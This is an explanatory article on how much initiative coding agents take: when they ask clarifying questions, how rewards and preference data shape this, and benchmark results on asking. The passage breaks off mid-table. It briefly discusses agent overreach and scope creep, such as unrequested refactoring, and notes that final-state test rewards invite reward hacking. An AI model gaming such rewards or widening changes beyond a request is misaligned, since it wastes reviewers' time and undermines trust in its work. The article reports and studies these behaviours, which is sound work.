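# Preferences about coding-agent initiative: when to ask, when to act, how far to go

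## What does a coding agent decide for itself, and how do people's judgements reach its training?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands in a loop to carry out a user's request. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent inside the Cursor code editor. The model runs inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and rules about when to stop for the user. A request seldom settles whether the agent should ask the user before acting, or how much of the surrounding code it may change. The agent's initiative is what it decides for itself on these points. Developers differ in how much initiative they want, and the same developer may want more on one task than on another.

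Take the request "Fix the date bug in the export". Suppose the application writes customers' orders to a spreadsheet file, and an order from 3 April shows up as 04/03/2026, which the user's colleagues read as 4 March. An agent could respond in at least four ways:

- It asks which date format the user wants.
- It changes the one line of export code that sets the format, and picks a format itself.
- It changes that line and also refactors the date module, shared code that the invoices and reports use too. (Refactoring means restructuring code without intending to change what it does.)
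- It explains what causes the bug and waits.

The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the agent needs to know to do what the user wants, in this case the format. Its scope, the set of changes and actions it states or reasonably implies, is also a little unclear. Changing the line in the export is clearly within scope. Cleaning up the date module might be too, if the team has complained about inconsistent dates for months. For most users, though, the clean-up would be scope creep, an unrequested change added to a requested one, and it would greatly lengthen the diff (the list of added and removed lines that a reviewer has to read). Overreach is a broader term for any action beyond the scope. If the user had typed "why are the dates in the export wrong?", even the one-line fix would be overreach, because the user didn't ask for an edit.

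### Where the choices fall in the agent's loop

On a request like this, an agent typically reads the export code, plans a fix, edits the file, runs the tests and reports back. The underlying mechanism is simpler and doesn't enforce the order of these steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's command-line agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its own instructions, a list of tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file, or a message for the user. If it's a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. When the model returns a message without tool calls, the turn ends and control goes back to the user.

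Initiative therefore consists of many small choices between making another tool call and sending the user a message. While reading, the agent may find that every other export in the codebase writes dates as 2026-04-03, which makes a question about the format mostly unnecessary, or it may find several formats in use, which makes the question more pressing. Planning is a good time to ask because there are no edits to undo yet. The agent tends to widen the task during editing, when it opens the date module and finds two near-identical formatting functions. It can also widen the task after a test run, when an invoice test fails for an unrelated reason and the agent either fixes the problem or just mentions it. In the closing message, the agent can state which format it assumed or leave the user to find out.

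Bolin notes that the message ending a turn may be a follow-up question, so that harness handles "Which format do you want?" and "I fixed it" as the same kind of event. Anthropic instead has a dedicated tool for asking, AskUserQuestion. According to its developer documentation, the model calls the tool when a task has several valid approaches. Each call carries one to four questions with two to four options each, and the work pauses until an answer arrives. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* states that the tool was meant to improve the model's ability to ask questions. A harness can also leave an agent without this tool, which may be why an agent never asks. Subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a job, don't have it, and a developer who gives an agent a restricted tool list has to include it explicitly.

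### Clarifying questions and permission prompts

Agents also stop to ask permission for a particular action ("may I edit this file?"), which is different from asking a clarifying question to find out what the user wants ("day first or month first?"). In Anthropic's design, the harness checks each tool call against deny rules, the current permission mode and allow rules, and asks the user only if none of these determines whether the call is allowed. Codex's prompt includes instructions on when the model should request permission for shell commands, in a block separate from the user's request.

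Permission prompts and clarifying questions serve different purposes, though both interrupt the work and, in Anthropic's toolkit, reach the application through the same callback function. A user can approve every permission prompt in the export task and still get the wrong date format, because none of the prompts was about the format. Similarly, someone who switches off permission prompts because they are tired of approving test runs has not told the agent to guess what they want. A count of how often an agent "checked in" therefore means little unless it separates the two. According to Anthropic's documentation, clarifying questions are especially common in plan mode, where the agent explores the codebase and asks questions before it proposes a plan, so an agent's rate of asking depends on the mode as well as the model.

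### From comparisons to a reward

The harness shapes some of this behaviour through instructions and settings. Training shapes much of the rest, and one standard way to get people's judgements into training starts with pairwise comparisons. Someone looks at two outputs for the same request, say the one-line fix and the fix with the refactored date module, and picks the better one. Records of such verdicts are preference data. (The term also covers ordinary reactions that developers choose to treat as verdicts.)

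To turn verdicts into scores, researchers commonly use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each output a hidden score $r$ and ties the probability of a verdict to the gap between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

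Developers then train a reward model, usually itself a language model, to produce such a score for any request and output. They adjust it to make the verdicts people gave as probable as possible under the formula. The trained reward model can score outputs no person has looked at, which makes it useful for reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task several times, the reward model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

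Developers usually also subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write this penalty as a coefficient $\gamma$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Leaving aside another term they add to keep solutions diverse, the agent that does best on this objective gives each output its original probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\gamma)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

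When people disagree about a behaviour, training can turn a modest majority preference into a near-universal habit. Suppose 60 of 100 developers prefer the one-line fix and 40 prefer the refactoring. The formula translates that split into a score gap of $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. Suppose also that the original model produced the two equally often. With an illustrative value of $\gamma = 1$, the trained agent would choose the one-line fix 60% of the time, matching the split. With $\gamma = 0.1$, also illustrative, training holds the agent much less closely to the original model, and it would choose the one-line fix about 98% of the time. Training can avoid this if the request and its context contain whatever distinguishes the two groups, such as a project file that states a team's policy on clean-ups, because the reward model can then learn different scores for different contexts. If the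 comparison data records no such information, the reward model cannot tell the groups apart.

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require the verdicts to come from people, either. Yu and colleagues apply it to whole runs of a coding agent, and an automated check supplies every "preference" in their data by ranking a run whose final code passes the unit tests above a run whose code fails them.

### What passing tests can reward

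Tests are the obvious source of reward for coding agents because a computer can run them millions of times without human judgement. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team builds a test-based reward from a pull request, a proposed code change that project maintainers review. Their pipeline separates the fix from its tests, restores the repository to its state before the fix, and checks that the tests fail on the buggy code and pass on the repaired code. The agent then gets the buggy repository and a task description, and its reward depends on whether its code passes the tests.

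Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, use a slightly richer version, in which the reward is the fraction of target checks that the agent's code passes but drops to zero if the agent breaks any test that passed before. *CodeMidas* (2026) also relies on running tests and uses no reward model.

Now run the export request through a reward like this, in a training environment where nobody is there to answer. The one-line fix scores full marks if it produces the format that the tests check. The fix with the refactored date module scores exactly the same, provided the refactoring breaks nothing. So tests do discourage careless widening, but they are blind to a wide change that works, however long it takes a reviewer to read. The agent that asks which format the user wants leaves the repository unfixed and scores zero, and so does the agent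 that explains the bug and waits. A wrong guess also scores zero. Guessing therefore never does worse than asking, and does better whenever the guess happens to be right. The Qwen Team put the general point compactly when they write that unit tests cover only "a thin layer of intent". Their tests also judge only the final state of the repository, so how the agent got there leaves no trace in the reward. (This opens the door to reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward in a way the designers did not intend.)

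The choice of training tasks probably widens the gap. The KwaiKAT Team (2026), in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, found raw issue descriptions too vague to train on, so they regenerate each one with explicit requirements and interface constraints, then discard any that remain ambiguous or underspecified. The Qwen Team also filter out unclear tasks and report better results on two benchmarks when they do. This is sensible if the reward is a fixed set of tests, because it would be unfair to fail an agent on a requirement it was never given. But a request like "Fix the date bug in the export" would then either reach the agent with the format already filled in or be discarded, so the agent gets little practice at noticing when something is missing.

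### Rewards that mix tests and behaviour

Current training uses more than tests. The KwaiKAT Team start with tests, then score how the agent worked, including how faithfully it followed the specification and how small it kept the patch. They use these scores to remove or down-weight passing runs that took shortcuts, and as positive and negative signals for preference learning. At this stage, a working but sprawling fix to the export could lose to the one-line version, though tests alone would pass both.

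The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model for the Cursor editor with rewards for code that is correct, succinct and consistent with software engineering principles. The team writes that a strong agent should construct the minimal changes that solve the task. They also reward coding style and communication, and penalise poor tool use, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 post on the successor model, describes some training tasks in which an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it, with the existing tests serving as the reward. For style and communication, Cursor inserts short written hints in the same training run at the point where the model could have behaved better.

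In both cases the developers of the model decided that smaller changes are better. That may well match what most users want, but it is a general policy set in advance, and it would favour the one-line fix even for the team that had been waiting for someone to clean up the date module. (Cursor separately uses real user interactions as reward signals, which brings in users' own reactions.)

Composer 2's reward also includes a charge for effort:

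$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the curvature. The penalty for one extra unit of effort is $(1+kx)^{-q}$, which shrinks as the run gets longer. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$ (values picked for illustration), the penalty for the first unit is ten times the penalty for one added after 99 others. Cursor uses this to make the model quick on easy requests while letting it think longer on hard ones. As a side effect, one more look around the codebase adds a relatively large penalty on a small job like the export bug, even when that look would have settled the format.

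It is harder to establish whether such penalties change initiative much in practice. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward for the company's coding model as $R = S - \lambda_e C$, where $S$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the run's cost and $\lambda_e$ sets how heavily that cost is penalised at each effort level. The formula has no separate term for asking or for the size of the diff. Users had complained that the previous model, SWE-1.7, explored too much on simple tasks. At medium effort, SWE-2 typically takes 18 steps before it starts making real edits, whereas SWE-1.7 took 48 (both figures are medians). Cognition believes the cost penalty helped, but SWE-2 also builds on a much larger base model, so it's unclear how much of the change the penalty explains. *LEGO-RL* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, between the start and end of a single training run,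 in which the agent went from exploring 3.45 files before its first edit to exploring 6.92. Reinforcement learning can evidently make an agent explore either less or more before it edits, depending on the set-up.

Cursor measures initiative directly. The team runs an intent evaluation for ambiguous prompts, an "eager editing" evaluation for questions where the model should leave the code alone, and another for how the model handles interruptions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* presents these as evaluations scored against written rubrics, not as part of the reward. A poor result would presumably affect training only if someone at Cursor decided to add a reward to address it, as the team did for some other habits it noticed during training.

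## When is a clarifying question worth the interruption?

An evaluation like Cursor's test for ambiguous prompts depends on a standard for when an agent should ask. Interface researchers developed a fairly general one long before language models could code. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, an assistant that read the email a Microsoft Outlook user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

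### Thresholds for acting and asking

Horvitz assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. Write $A$ for acting, $G$ for the user having the goal in question, and $\neg$ for "not". The expected utility of acting is

$$eu(A) = P(G)\,u(A,G) + (1-P(G))\,u(A,\neg G)$$

and the formula for doing nothing has the same shape, with $\neg A$ in place of $A$. Plotted against $P(G)$, both are straight lines. Setting them equal gives the probability above which acting is better:

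$$P^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}$$

The numerator is the harm done by an unwanted action. The denominator adds the loss from failing to take a wanted one.

Asking adds another line to the plot. It usually does slightly worse than acting when the user has the goal, because the user has to answer first, but much better when the user doesn't. As the probability that the user has the goal rises, the best choice changes from inaction to asking at one threshold, and from asking to acting at a second.

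Suppose an agent fixing the export bug must decide whether to refactor the date module too. With illustrative numbers, doing what the user wants scores 1, an unwanted refactoring scores 0, and leaving out a wanted one scores 0.6, since the user can still request it later. Asking scores 0.9 either way. The agent should then leave the module alone if the probability that the user wants the refactoring is below 0.25, ask if it is between 0.25 and 0.9, and refactor if it is above 0.9. If the user is busy and asking scores only 0.7, the agent should never ask, and should refactor only if the probability is above about 0.71.

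Horvitz describes how the threshold for acting shifts with the user's situation. It rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is rushed, because they lose more if the system fails to help. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds themselves.

### What an answer is worth

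Horvitz's thresholds take the utility of asking as given. Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) offers a way to calculate it. The value of a piece of information is how much better, on average, the best decision would turn out if made after learning it rather than now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language-model agents. The agent assigns probabilities to what the user might want, simulates the possible replies to a question, and works out how much each reply would improve its choice. It asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

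This method does better than a fixed confidence threshold ("ask if less than 90% sure"), which ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested both on a guessing game in which a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method scored 14.14 and the best-tuned confidence threshold scored 11.49. None of their tests involved coding, but a coding agent faces a similar mix of stakes when it is unsure about both a column heading and a database migration.

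A question can also resolve a lot of uncertainty and still be worthless, because every answer leads to the same action. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) turns this into a check that an agent can run. It first discards questions that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs under each of two plausible answers, runs all six on the same inputs, and keeps the question only if the two groups produce consistently different outputs. This works for questions about behaviour, such as "Day first or month first?", which would pass easily, but not for questions about scope. "Shall I refactor the date module too?" would fail because refactoring isn't supposed to change any output, even though users may care a great deal about the answer.

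### The rule in minutes

For the export bug, the calculation reduces to four quantities:

- $p$ is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong.
- $r$ is the cost of a wrong guess, which includes noticing it, explaining it, redoing the work and reviewing it again.
- $c$ is the cost of the question, which includes answering it, getting back to what one was doing, and any time the work stands still.
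- $a$ is the chance that the answer settles the matter.

Guessing costs $p \times r$ on average. Asking costs $c$, and with probability $1-a$ the answer doesn't help and the agent falls back on its guess, so the total is $c + (1-a) \times p \times r$. Asking is cheaper when

$$a \times p \times r > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{c}{a \times r}$$

The product on the left is Howard's value of information, in minutes.

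Suppose $a$ is 0.9, a wrong date format wastes 20 minutes ($r$) and the question takes 2 ($c$). The agent should ask when $p$ exceeds 2/18, or about 0.11. If the user is at lunch and a question would stall the work for 60 minutes, the threshold rises to 60/18, which is more than 3. Since $p$ can't exceed 1, the agent should guess even if it is probably wrong. But if a mistake would waste 600 minutes, the threshold is 60/540, or about 0.11 again. For a given $a$, the threshold depends only on the ratio of $c$ to $r$.

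(Counting a stalled minute the same as a minute of someone's attention is a strong simplification. A person at lunch may not mind the delay at all, in which case $c$ is still about 2.)

### Why two reasonable users disagree

Suppose the agent estimates $p$ at 0.3. If the developer is watching the terminal, asking saves an expected 5.4 minutes and takes 2, so the agent should ask. Now suppose another developer is busy debugging something else. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10–15 minutes to recover from on-screen interruptions during bug fixes, and 30–60 minutes during architecture and security tasks. Adding 10–15 minutes to $c$ raises the threshold to between 0.67 and 0.94, and adding 30 raises it above 1, which $p$ can never reach. These figures probably overstate the time lost to an agent's question, since a user can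 often leave it until a natural break. Still, it would be reasonable for the first developer to want the question and for the second to resent it.

The time lost to a mistake varies at least as much. If the export feeds a throwaway report, 20 minutes may be too high an estimate. If a customer's accounting software imports the file overnight, a wrong format might waste 300 minutes, and a 2-minute question is worth asking at any $p$ above 0.7%. One user can therefore be right that an agent asks too much while another is right that the same agent asks too little.

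Much of the variation in $r$ depends on how easily the change can be undone. If the agent edits the export on a separate branch and the user checks the output immediately, a wrong guess might waste 5 minutes, and the threshold rises to 0.44. If the agent instead converts the dates stored in a production database, "03/04/2026" may become 4 March with no record of the original text. Without a backup, nobody can undo that, so even a small doubt justifies a question.

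Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, account for reversibility by counting the user's correction as information too, so acting becomes a way to find out what the user wants. They tested this on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users. When users could correct a wrong answer, their method asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections combined, while the other methods tested needed more. Wrong answers in that test did no lasting harm, so the result applies much better to the one-line fix than to the database conversion.

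A mistake also gets harder to undo as the agent builds on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing information from task descriptions and supplying it at set points during the run. The table gives the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts when the missing information was the task's goal.

| When the agent learned the goal | Coding tasks | Short tool-use tasks |
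|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 86% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% | 44% |
| 90% | 71% | 39% |
| Never | 46% | 40% |

A late answer didn't help on the tool-use tasks, but it still helped considerably on the coding tasks, which contradicts the abstract's general claim that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The coding figures come from only 21 task-model pairs, and the rise from 67% to 71% is presumably noise. The results suggest that coding agents should ask early, but that a late question can still be worth asking.

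### Alternatives to stopping and asking

So far the choice has been between a silent guess and a question that blocks the work. Agents have better options than either. The next table compares some for the export bug, with $p$ at 0.3, $a$ at 0.9, $r$ at 20 minutes and a question that costs 2 minutes if the user is present and 60 if not. The other inputs are guesses too:

- A stated assumption takes half a minute to read and cuts the cost of a mistake to 8 minutes, because the user spots it immediately.
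- A plan takes 3 minutes to read and catches a wrong guess 80% of the time. If the user is away, waiting for approval costs 60 minutes in all.
- A search of the repository takes a minute and finds the right format 60% of the time.

| Option | Expected cost, user present | Expected cost, user away |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 6.0 min | 6.0 min |
| Ask and wait | 2.6 min | 60.6 min |
| State the assumption and proceed | 2.9 min | 2.9 min |
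| Show a plan and wait for approval | 4.2 min | 61.2 min |
| Search first, then ask (or state an assumption if the user is away) | 2.0 min | 2.2 min |

**Searching first** works well here, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that is missing one requirement and can look for it in existing records or ask a person. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search would find it half the time, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If the earlier searches fail, the probability falls to 0.21 for the second and 0.04 for the fifth. How long the agent should search depends on the penalty for interrupting. In their example, where each period of delay carries a penalty of 1, an agent with nothing else to do should ask immediately if the interruption penalty is 1.5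 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. They assume that whatever the agent finds is correct, which is optimistic for a codebase. The invoices may use the same ambiguous format as the export, and copying it would spread the bug.

Stating an assumption is nearly as good as asking when the user is present and far better when they are away, but it only works if the user reads the message and the action is reversible. The agent can also make the assumption easier to correct, for example by putting the format in a single named constant that takes seconds to change. Horvitz similarly recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't identify the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week.

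**Showing a plan** looks poor in the table because the table covers a case with only one known doubt. A plan is worth reading because it can expose guesses that the agent didn't recognise as guesses. In the developer survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than requested (51%). A plan that names the files to be changed could reveal any of these before the first edit. For a one-line fix, though, the diff is quicker to read than the plan.

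Batching questions reduces the time lost to interruptions. If regaining concentration takes 10 minutes and each answer takes 1, four separate questions take 44 minutes, while four asked together take 14. Once an agent has one question worth asking, each extra one takes only a minute, so the threshold for asking it falls to about 0.06. The agent should then also ask about doubts it would otherwise have settled by guessing, but it can foresee only some of them. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations between clients and freelance developers on Upwork. On average, 69% of the requirements that were missing from the initial request and came up later did so in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest took longer to emerge, however willing the client was to talk.

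**Working while the question waits** removes most of the cost of an absent user. If the agent has an hour of work that doesn't depend on the date format, $c$ falls from 60 back to about 2. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work left should sometimes ask sooner than one without any, because the answer can arrive while it works. They also let the agent keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In one of their examples, this option slightly lowers the total cost, from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. A low rate of questions is therefore a poor measure of a good agent. In the Codex and Claude Code designs described earlier, however, a question ends the turn or pauses the work, so an agent needs extra support from its harness to keep working after it asks.

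### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule requires an estimate of $p$, which agents are bad at producing. They often don't notice that anything is missing, so they never estimate $p$. When Fang and colleagues simply prompted GPT-5.5 to ask or write code, it asked only 15% of the questions their benchmark counts as necessary. More thinking may not fix this, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to ask less as their reasoning effort increased.

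The harm from a bad estimate depends on $r$ and $c$. With the original numbers, a needless question wastes 2 minutes, while failing to ask when the guess is wrong wastes 16 minutes on average. If each mistake wastes 600 minutes, that average rises to 538. So an agent whose estimate may be unreliable should lean towards asking when mistakes waste a lot of time and the user is around, and towards guessing when mistakes waste little time and the user is away.

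Users can't always answer, either. A salesperson who reports the export bug may not know which format the customer's import accepts. If $a$ is 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.11 to 0.5. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software engineering, distinguishes whether users can answer a question from how much the missing information affects success. Rewording the question sometimes helps. The salesperson could probably say which of two sample spreadsheets looks right.

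Worse, a confident wrong answer can overturn a correct guess, but the rule assumes that an unhelpful answer leaves the agent where it started. If wrong answers overturn 5% of correct guesses, the threshold rises from 0.11 to about 0.16. The agent can also misread a correct answer. Li and colleagues had agents question a simulated client, then quizzed them on the requirements. The agents got 2.8–6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed wrong, depending on the model.

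A mistake often takes time from people other than the person who answers the question. Suppose a wrong format takes 5 minutes of the requester's time and another 25 from a reviewer and a colleague in accounting. The agent should ask when $p$ exceeds 0.44 if it counts only the requester's time, but when $p$ exceeds 0.07 if it counts everyone's. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites a study of 600 rejected pull requests from agents, in which the reasons for rejection included misalignment with the task and unwanted features. Someone had usually spent time reviewing these pull requests before they were rejected. An agent that learns only from the requester's reactions would tend to ask too rarely, because those reactions don't reflect the time other people lose.

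Finally, one person may be supervising several agents. Wang and colleagues describe two Codex agents that stop at the same moment, one to ask which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, the other to ask whether a coupon and a loyalty discount can be combined. Answering either question delays the other, so $c$ depends on what else is in the queue. They prove that no score calculated from each task separately can always pick the right question to answer first. In one case, an urgent task should come first when it competes with a single other task, but should wait when a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, because a search will probably settle the urgent one. Their own method adds a penalty for each pair of tasks that compete for the person's attention, and in simulations it cut costs by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. It relies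 on a central controller that has the probability of each search succeeding, which real agents would also have to estimate.

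## Do coding agents ask when they should, and does asking help?

Researchers usually test this by hiding part of a task's description and letting the agent question a simulated user, a language model or script that has the missing information. Asking helped if the agent solves more tasks with questions than without. If it also asks questions when the description is complete, it asks too much.

### Noticing a gap and using the answer

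Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, built such a test from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on GitHub, with tests that check each fix. Human annotators had already confirmed that these issues contain enough information to solve them. GPT-4o then summarised each issue, under instructions to convey the general problem but leave out so much that a coding agent couldn't solve it. The agents worked under three conditions:

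- **Full**: the agent gets the original issue and the developers' discussion of it.
- **Hidden**: the agent gets only the summary and has nobody to ask.
- **Interaction**: the agent gets the summary and a simulated user, also GPT-4o, who has the original issue, the discussion and the locations of the files to change.

The design separates three abilities: noticing that information is missing, asking for it, and using the answer. The researchers measured the third by requiring the models to ask questions, because they otherwise almost never did. When required to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the solve rate it had with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

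The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and the percentages make asking look more helpful than it was. For example, an agent that solves 50% of issues with full information, 30% without it and 40% with questions reaches 80% of its full performance but recovers only half of what it lost. The paper also gives two conflicting solve rates for Sonnet 4 with questions, one below 50% and one above 60%, so the 89% deserves some caution. The evidence that questions helped at all is stronger, since the improvement over guessing was statistically significant for all six models.

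The researchers tested whether agents noticed missing information by randomly giving each agent either the full issue or the summary and making questions optional. They also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions.

| Model | Gaps missed, neutral instructions | Gaps missed, strong encouragement | Needless questions, neutral instructions | Needless questions, strong encouragement |
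|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 improved on both counts when encouraged to ask. Llama 3.1 went from asking about half the time to asking nearly always, whether or not anything was missing, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. So a prompt line such as "ask if anything is unclear" can change how often an agent asks without making it better at judging when to ask.

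The scoring probably understates how often agents ask questions. The test counts only questions in the first three turns, on the grounds that models that don't engage early rarely do so later. But in the compulsory test, the Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the codebase before asking, as the asking rule in the previous section recommends. The test would count an agent that searches for five turns and then asks a good question as having missed the gap.

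Agents also seem to ask better questions when they explore first. Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0 questions and Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0, but they got almost the same amount of information, measured by how much the answers shifted a numerical representation of what the agent knew. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that someone reporting a bug wouldn't know. Haiku 3.5 asked three questions regardless of the issue.

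### A second agent that looks for doubts

Part of the difficulty may be that one model has to both carry out the request and question it. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) gives these jobs to separate agents. One navigates the repository and edits code, while the other, the intent agent, reads the record of the work so far and judges whether something important is missing. On an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a 2025 model), the two agents solved 69.4% of issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could ask questions.

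*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an online summary of the paper's June revision, gives two figures for interpreting these results. The agent solved 54.8% of the issues without asking any questions and 70.4% when given the complete issues. (A comment posted alongside *Ask or Assume?* gives the second figure as 70.8%, a difference of two issues.) The single agent therefore recovered about 41% of the loss, and the pair recovered about 94%.

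The same summary gives decent evidence that the pair asked about the harder issues, and that missing information was a large part of what made them hard. The pair asked about 344 of the 500 issues and solved 227 of those. By subtraction, the agent that couldn't ask solved 153 of the same 344, or 44%. On the 156 issues where the pair didn't ask, it solved 120 and the agent that couldn't ask solved 121, or 78%, so the pair lost almost nothing by not asking.

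This restraint depends on the model as well as the arrangement. With Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from 2026, the pair also solved 69.4%, but it asked about 87% of the issues. It averaged 8.7 questions a task, compared with 3.1 for Sonnet 4.5 on the tasks where it asked. The Sonnet pair also asked earlier than the single agent. It asked 42% of its questions early in the run and 43% in the middle, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it had already built on its guesses.

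It's less clear why the split helps. The intent agent may notice more because it doesn't also have to finish a fix. But the pair also uses extra computation to reread the work, and a single agent reminded to reread might improve similarly.

### Missed questions and needless ones

Every issue in Edwards and Schuster's set had details removed, so an agent that always asked would have looked good. The same is true of *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), which uses three ambiguous versions of each of 750 short programming problems. One version omits the goal, another omits technical constraints, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one. The main measure is the share of necessary points that an agent's questions cover.

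The eleven agents tested, none newer than 2025, did fairly well on the test. GPT5-Coder covered 87% of the points in its first reply. In longer dialogues with a scripted user, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best coverage, at 75%, and GPT5-Coder was the quickest, settling each missing constraint after an average of 1.5 turns, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. These scores suggest that agents can ask sensible questions when a test calls for them, but give little evidence of whether agents would choose to ask, or would hold back when a request is clear.

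*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide whether to ask. Two PhD students deleted details from 419 competition-style programming problems and wrote a question and answer for each gap, up to three per problem. On each turn, the model must either write the program or ask exactly one question. If its question matches one the students wrote, it gets the answer. Otherwise, it gets a reply saying that point is not ambiguous.

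A model can do badly on this test by missing listed questions or by asking unlisted ones. Precision is the share of its questions that hit a listed gap for the first time. Recall is the share of listed gaps that it asked about. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This average is close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't score well by asking one perfect question or many random ones.

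The turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR) also rewards asking early. Let $h_i$ be 1 if the question on turn $i$ hits a new listed gap and 0 if it doesn't, let $n$ be the number of questions asked and $K$ the number of gaps. Then

$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

TKQR gives a hit 1 point on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third, then divides the total by the best total possible with that many questions. Suppose a problem has two gaps. An agent that asks about both straight away scores 1. An agent that wastes its first question and hits one gap with its second scores 0.63/1.63, or 0.39. An agent that asks about one gap and then stops also scores 1, because its total is divided by the best possible total for a single question. TKQR therefore doesn't penalise stopping too soon, so it's best read alongside recall.

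Fang and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, and all scored between 0.07 and 0.30 on TKQR. Most asked too little. Problems had 1.65 gaps on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 questions per problem, and turning on its reasoning mode lowered that to 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.22 questions, but many of them were not about the gaps. When a problem had two gaps, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time.

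Some of these misses may not be real, though. Two of the three failures that the paper prints in full look doubtful. In one, the annotators deleted a sentence saying that a stack of cards never runs out. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack, but the request still said that the stack began with 100 cards. In the other, they deleted a worked example, and the model returned a palindrome that was too long, but the request still asked for a shortest one. A careful reader didn't need to ask in either case. If many of the listed gaps are like this, recall on this benchmark understates how well agents judge what is missing.

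### Looking for questions that change the program

The same group's October 2026 method, CONTRA, is meant to raise both precision and recall. It generates candidate questions over several rounds and keeps a question only if programs written under two different answers behave differently. It then picks one question at a time, dropping any that earlier answers have settled. Fang and colleagues tested it with newer models on the 419 problems plus 80 complete ones, where every question counts as needless. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5. The last column is a rough estimate calculated from precision, recall and the 690 gaps in the set.

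| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to ask or write code | 59% | 15% | 24% | about 175 |
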